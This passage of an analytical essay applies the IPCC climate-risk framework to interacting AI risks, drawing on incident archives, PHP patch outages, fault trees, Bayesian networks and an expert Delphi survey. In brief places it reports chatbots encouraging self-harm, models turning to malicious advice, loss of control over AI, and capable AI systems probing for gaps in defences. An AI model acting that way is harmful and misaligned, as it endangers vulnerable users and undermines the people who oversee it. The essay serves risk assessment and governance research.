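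More news coverage would help with the small numbers but much less with the bias. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of a separate archive called the AI Incident Database, notes that incident data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial cases. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

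Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of reports can be a poor measure of the rate of harm. They examined conversations in which people in the United States sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the OECD archive rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates are common partly because the archive may treat an article that appears more than four days after an event as a new event.

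They then estimated the underlying numbers from surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD archive | 8 | 77 |
| Conversations seeking this support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of archive entries rose almost tenfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds and the share of conversations that went wrong fell by almost half. These estimates are rough, because Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots respond as ChatGPT does. When they allowed for the uncertainty, the probability that exposure had risen while the rate of harm fell was only 59 per cent. Still, the table separates exposure from hazard, which is impossible with only a count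 of news reports.

### Data that could show an interaction

To estimate an interaction, an assessor needs data on the systems that did no harm as well as those that did. The following invented figures cover 10,000 hiring programs over one year.

| Faults | Programs in use | Programs that did harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 6,400 | 64 | 1% |
| Opacity only | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| Biased data only | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
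| Both | 400 | 100 | 25% |

Each fault alone adds 4 percentage points to the rate. If their effects added up, 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 per cent of programs with both faults would do harm, or 36 programs. The actual number is 100, so the interaction accounts for the other 64.

Even a complete archive of incidents would contain only the harmful programs. The same 100 cases could have come from about 1,100 programs with both faults, at a harm rate of 9 per cent and with no interaction between the faults. An assessor who saw many reports mentioning both faults could not tell whether the faults interacted.

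Even the full table would not prove that the faults cause the extra harm, since employers might use opaque programs trained on biased data mostly where recruiters are too busy to check them. Researchers could rule this out by randomly assigning recruiters to four versions of a program, with or without biased training data and with or without an explanation of each score, and counting the wrongful rejections. This experiment would work for hiring software in a laboratory, but not for testing whether two risks could together bring down a power grid.

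Better incident reports would also help. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which would make reports from different countries easier to compare. To show how risks interact, a report would have to record every contributing factor, the order in which they occurred and any safeguards in place. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, for example, assigns one main failure to each incident, so it can illustrate paths with several causes but cannot measure how common they are. Reports of near misses would show some of the responses that worked.

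Jackson and colleagues want to combine incident records with experiments and expert judgement, but say that nobody has a principled method for doing so yet. The companies that run AI systems hold much of the missing information, especially on how many people use the systems and for what, and may have reasons not to look for harm. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company collects little data, observes no harm and reports a probability of zero. A program that has done no harm in 300 independent uses could still have a true rate of harm of almost 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probabilities under several interpretations. A cautious assessor could use the upper limit, which in this example would mean entering 1 per cent instead of zero.

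## Interacting AI risks on a large scale, 2025 and 2026

An assessor using the scenario model rates one system in one setting, so the model is better suited to AI used in a court or a hospital than to a danger that many systems create together. At level 3 of the 2021 climate risk model, an assessor considers several whole risks at once. That approach should be most useful for catastrophic harm, because systems that each look acceptable may be dangerous in combination.

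The first safety frameworks that AI companies published were poorly suited to finding such combinations. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model". An assessor using that definition could clear several models individually, even if criminals could combine them to do something no single model allowed. The definition also left out indirect causes, such as an AI arms race that made a war more likely. Kasirzadeh suggested simulating how models interact, but doubted that the results would transfer easily to the real world. The EU's Code of Practice has since begun to account for interactions by treating a risk's ability to trigger or compound other risks as one sign that it is systemic.

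### Shared models, rebound effects and polycrises

Research on networks offers one way to describe these interactions. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) treat AI and its surroundings as a complex system, one with many parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone. They are especially concerned about foundation models, general models that other companies adapt for their own products. A small defect in a foundation model can reach every product built on it, even products that do different work, so failures in a bank and a hospital may have the same cause. Models that misbehave in one area, such as writing insecure code, also tend to misbehave in unrelated ones, such as giving malicious advice.

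Failures can also spread between networks. A power cut can take down the internet connections that a grid depends on, which leads to further power cuts. Kolt and colleagues imagine a similar loop in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres running the AI. In the climate model's terms, this is a cascade that returns to its starting point.

They take several ideas from climate policy, including rules that regulators revise as they learn, but they don't use the IPCC's four determinants. They focus mainly on how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, which has no obvious place in the IPCC's scheme. An assessor could count the connected systems under exposure, but the count would not show which of them would pass a failure on.

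AI can harm the environment through markets and habits as well as through its physical infrastructure. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) distinguish AI's direct use of electricity and water from the harm that follows when whole industries come to rely on it. They describe the second kind in three layers. Structural conditions, such as concentrated power and weak regulation, enable mechanisms that amplify harm, which eventually damage nature and people.

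One such mechanism is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to greater use. Suppose AI route planning cuts the fuel needed per delivery by 30 per cent, and customers order 60 per cent more because deliveries are cheaper. Total fuel use then rises by 12 per cent (0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12). A climate assessor would record the route planning as a response that raised the risk it was supposed to lower. Schön and colleagues report that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite efficiency gains and more renewable energy. This increase is compatible with a rebound but doesn't demonstrate one, since demand for computing might have grown as much anyway.

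The scheme's three layers are successive parts of one causal chain, while the climate model's three levels describe how many drivers and risks an assessor includes. Schön and colleagues based their scheme on a literature review and illustrated it with six interviews, two each on farming, oil and gas, and waste. They acknowledge that the interviews cannot establish how common these effects are. One of their recommendations is a proportionality test before developers release a model. Similar to the 2024 scoring method, the test would weigh the model's social benefits against its environmental harms and the injustice it may cause.

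Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the word "hazard", but in a different scheme. Chin divides each of six risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence. The risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control over AI, environmental damage and conflict between states. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model that can attack computers, the event is an attack, and the consequence is damage such as the loss of critical infrastructure. Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, which include whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI agent or several are involved, and whether the path to harm is linear.

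Exposure and vulnerability have no separate place in this scheme, although Chin's suggested measures include stronger cyber defences. Chin analyses the six risks separately but concedes that real risks are more entangled. In Chin's example, an AI race leads an authoritarian government to carry out an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. Chin calls this a "polycrisis" but doesn't classify it along the seven dimensions or estimate its probability. Classifying it would be difficult because Chin rates cyberattacks as linear and conflict between states as non-linear.

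| Work | Main concepts | Closest part of the climate model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Feedback, cascades, degree of connection | Cascading interaction | The four determinants |
| Schön and colleagues | Conditions, amplifying mechanisms, impacts | Responses that raise risk | Separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability |
| Chin | Hazard, event, consequence; seven dimensions | Hazard | Exposure and vulnerability as factors; interactions, except in one example |

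These works agree that AI risks interact, which gives some support to level 3. None of them applies the IPCC's scheme, so they don't support dividing each risk into the four determinants.

### When the repair causes the outage

In October 2026, OpenAI technology found two critical flaws in the programming language PHP (Scribner, *Black October*, 2026). About 70 per cent of the world's websites depend on PHP, and governments and companies worked through the night to update their software (ABC News, *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability*, 2026). The FBI warned that attackers could use the flaws to run their own code on other people's servers. On 21 October, some organisations in Europe and the United States took their websites offline for repairs (AsiaOne, *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*, 2026).

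In November, several large organisations had outages within a week. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations.

| Date | Organisation | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
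| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance", according to the agency; PHP patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI. Officials attributed only the NSA's outage to the PHP repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back as expected after patching. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports that the network NSA staff use for classified messages was disrupted for three days.

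Even this link is not fully established. Clayton was referring to patching that followed the October alert, but *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), a report from the second day of the disruption, said it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw. The chain from AI to the NSA's outage is plausible, and an official supports its last step, but the first step, that AI found the flaw, is less certain.

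At level 1, an assessor would consider only the risk that attackers break into an organisation through PHP. In the climate model's terms, the flaw in PHP is a driver of the hazard, although security researchers call it a "vulnerability". The exposure is everything that runs on PHP. Vulnerability covers whatever would make a break-in more damaging, such as having no backups. The response is the patch, which at this level only lowers the risk.

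At level 2, the assessor would notice that the patch also affects the hazard, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old software with the new. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that criminals now use language models for this. Releasing a patch therefore protects organisations that install it at once but puts slower ones in more danger. The slower ones may well have old equipment and few staff, so the response compounds with their vulnerability.

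The assessment treats outages as a separate risk at level 3, where the response to one risk becomes the hazard in another. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability are easy to identify here, although Reisinger and colleagues had said that they do not generally apply to risks from responses. The hazard is a faulty update, the exposure is everyone who relies on the updated system, and the vulnerability is the lack of an alternative. The scenario model's category for harmful side effects, ancillary risk, would cover the outage only if a regulation had required the update.

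The labels also help distinguish the November events. If AI did find the flaw behind the NSA's outage, the discovery, the patch and the outage form a cascade. On the available evidence, the other outages were separate events whose effects on the public added up, so six headlines in a week were not evidence of one large cascade.

Whether level 3 changes a decision is a harder test. Imagine two hospitals that take each other's emergency patients and run the same software. An urgent update has a 15 per cent chance of crashing it, and a crash costs a hospital €1 million. Waiting a week for a tested version leaves a 2 per cent chance of an attack that would cost €10 million. Each hospital compares

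0.15 × €1 million = €150,000 for updating tonight

with

0.02 × €10 million = €200,000 for waiting,

and both decide to update tonight. But because their software is identical, the update will crash both or neither. If having no emergency care in the area costs €20 million, the expected loss is

0.15 × €20 million = €3 million.

Now suppose the second hospital waits one day and updates only if the first is still running. The first hospital's expected loss is still €150,000. The extra day without the update adds a 0.3 per cent chance of an attack on the second, or €30,000 in expected loss. If the first hospital crashes, the second has to wait a week for a repaired version, which adds 0.15 × 0.02 × €10 million = €30,000. The total expected loss is €210,000. Neither hospital assessed its own risk wrongly, but only someone who looked at both would have thought of staggering the updates.

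### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers had tools for this kind of problem long before anyone applied the IPCC framework to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews these tools and considers how to adapt them to advanced AI.

A fault tree starts from the event the analyst wants to prevent and works backwards to its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". For the two hospitals, the event is that neither can take emergency patients. Two separate attacks could cause it, or an attack on one and a power failure at the other. If both update tonight, a single faulty update is also enough. Engineers call each smallest sufficient set of causes a minimal cut set, and a set with only one cause is an obvious place to start. The fault tree leads to the same remedy as the level 3 assessment, but more systematically.

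An event tree works forwards from a first event through a series of yes-or-no questions. Does the update crash the first hospital? Has the second already installed it? Can staff work from paper records? Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that outcome, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier answers. If staff have a 40 per cent chance of coping on paper when one hospital is down but only 10 per cent when both are, the analyst has to use 10 per cent on the branch where both crash.

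A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which factors influence which, together with the probability of each factor given those that influence it. It can represent a shared cause, which the labels "aggregate", "compounding" and "cascading" can miss. Take an organisation where 30 per cent of the servers are old. A certain update crashes 30 per cent of the old servers and 5 per cent of the newer ones, and attackers get into 10 per cent of the old and 1 per cent of the newer ones. Age is the only link between crashes and break-ins. Across all servers, the rates are

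0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 12.5 per cent for crashes

and

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 3.7 per cent for break-ins.

Now one server crashes. The chance that it is old rises from 30 per cent to 0.09 / 0.125 = 72 per cent. The chance that attackers have got into it is then

0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.01 = 7.5 per cent,

about twice what it was before. The crash did not let anyone in, but it is a reason to check that server first. An assessor who had recorded crashes and break-ins as two risks that don't affect each other would have been right and would still have missed this.

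| Tool | Starting point | Handling of interactions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model, level 3 | Several risks, each with four determinants | Three labels | No method of calculation |
| Fault tree | An event to prevent | Combinations of causes that are sufficient together | Covers one unwanted event at a time |
| Event tree | A first event | Each step can depend on earlier ones | Grows quickly as steps are added |
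| Bayesian network | A diagram of influences | Conditional probabilities, updated with new evidence | The diagram itself is a strong assumption that is hard to check |

The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. To show the grid and the internet causing each other to fail, an analyst has to include a separate node for each at every hour or day modeled. The climate model can use a single two-way arrow to show that two risks worsen each other, but not by how much.

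Touzet and colleagues also describe System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for accidents in which no component breaks. The analyst maps who gives instructions to whom and asks when an instruction would be unsafe. For example, a security team's sensible order to update everything immediately becomes dangerous if the backup system is switched off for maintenance. This may be the most useful tool for analysing rushed repairs, because the people involved are usually following instructions.

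The engineering tools are better for calculating a risk, but the IPCC framework is more useful earlier, when assessors are deciding which factors to include. According to Touzet and colleagues, most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure only what a model can do, which is at best an indication of hazard. An assessor who also had to fill in exposure, vulnerability and response would see straight away that these three had not been assessed. The four determinants could provide the factors for a Bayesian network, which assessors could then use to calculate the risk.

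### What 272 experts were and weren't asked

Estimates of large-scale AI risks have to rely largely on judgement. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The experts rated only risks within their expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

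The experts estimated the severity of each risk over five years, both if companies and governments carry on as usual and if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5, as usual | Chance of catastrophe, as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
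| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10 per cent with mitigation, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent. The survey did not specify the mitigation measures, and the experts did not say which ones they had in mind, so they may have imagined quite different policies. The gap between the columns is therefore a rough guide to how much the experts expect from responses in general.

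The experts rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable groups, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. Companies that develop AI mostly received a 3 or 4, and providers of computing power and data received a 2. Among the 14 sectors, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable, and gave lower ratings to sectors that use less AI, such as hotels and farming. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

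The study defines an actor's vulnerability as its exposure together with its sensitivity to harm. This merges two of the IPCC's determinants, so a high rating doesn't show whether a group is vulnerable because it uses AI constantly or because it could not recover from a mistake, two problems that would need different remedies. The rating also measures only the harm an actor would suffer, not the harm that would pass through it to others. A cloud company may easily survive a failure that thousands of its customers do not, and the customers' dependence on the company is what matters in a level 3 assessment.

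Above all, the experts rated the risks one by one. The study did not ask how likely two catastrophes were to occur together, and a footnote says that they are probably correlated. This leaves a great deal open. Suppose, for simplicity, that 18 of the risks each have exactly a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85 per cent.

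If 18 catastrophes each have a 10 per cent probability and either all occur together or not at all, the probability of at least one is also 10 per cent. The expected number is 18 × 0.10 = 1.8 whether they are linked in this way or independent. The ratings are compatible with both cases, but a government would prepare very differently for one or two separate disasters than for a small chance of 18 at once.

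Some of the 24 risks also overlap. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges. Adding the two percentages would count the same attack twice. The experts considered national security highly vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks, but that rating would not naturally include an agency that loses its network while defending itself against them.

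The percentages also call for caution. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered, and domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. A purely financial loss could also count as a "catastrophe", and such a loss is far more likely than the collapse of a civilisation. The rankings of risks and vulnerable groups are probably more reliable than any single percentage.

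### Too many links, too few data and opponents that learn

A sceptic could argue that the experts were right to rate the 24 risks separately, because every risk interacts with every other. The risks form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. In a Bayesian network, a factor with ten yes-or-no influences needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of influences. On this view, nobody could estimate all the probabilities, and trying to would leave assessors no time to reduce the risks.

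An assessor doesn't need them all, however. The hospitals only needed to know that they ran identical software and that each was the other's backup, because those links changed the decision. Fault trees narrow the search in a similar way by identifying the smallest sets of causes that can produce a failure. Kolt and colleagues offer regulators a simpler rule, which is to look first at systems that many others depend on. These methods work for links that somebody has already thought of. A list of 276 pairs is at least a reminder to check the unlikely ones briefly. It would also have been reasonable to ask the Delphi panel which ten pairs worried them most.

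The lack of past data is a more serious difficulty, since there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how AI risks combine. But data may exist for individual steps in a chain of events even if the whole chain has never happened. A software company knows how often its updates fail, and a hospital can test whether its staff can work on paper. For steps without data, analysts can question experts in a structured way. In a 2025 study by Murray that Touzet and colleagues review, cybersecurity specialists looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. For each level of difficulty, they estimated the chance that an attacker using such a model would complete one particular step of an attack. This chance is much easier to estimate than the likelihood of a catastrophe, and analysts can use Bayesian methods to update the estimate as evidence arrives.

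Kolt and colleagues add that waiting for better data can be the most harmful choice. If a fault has reached 10 systems and the number doubles every day, it will reach 10 × 2⁷ = 1,280 after a week, while the burden of an early precaution grows much more slowly. This argument depends on the fault spreading this way, and most faults don't. A regulator who shut down every widely used product at the first sign of trouble would do a lot of damage, as the rush to patch also shows. But a regulator can find out beforehand how closely a product is connected to others, which gives some indication of which faults could spread.

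The last objection concerns a real difference between AI and the weather, which is that an attacker looks for gaps in the defences, and a sufficiently capable AI system might too. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to obtain passwords. A simple model gives every attempt the same chance of success. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 per cent. But the criminals learn from their failures. If they have tripled their chance by the time they start the next 100, the probability is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ = 26 per cent. If the first 100 attempts all failed, an assessor who took this as evidence of a good defence would have become more confident even though the risk had increased.

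The IPCC framework can at least represent an attacker who adapts to a response, because it recognises that a response may affect the hazard. Assessors should therefore treat any estimate of the hazard as out of date once the response is in place. It also makes sense to favour measures that work however the attacker behaves. An offline backup protects a hospital's records against both known and new methods of attack, and just as well against a bad update. Such measures reduce vulnerability, and an attacker's learning weakens them less than it weakens a filter or a detector.

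For the worst outcomes, all five of the other industries that Touzet and colleagues examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with guarantees that certain events cannot occur under stated conditions. Such a guarantee would hold even against an opponent that learns, as long as the conditions were met. Developers cannot yet give one for the behaviour of today's large models, because the models' internal workings are produced by training and not designed part by part. For now, the firmest guarantees cover what surrounds a model, such as which machines it can reach.
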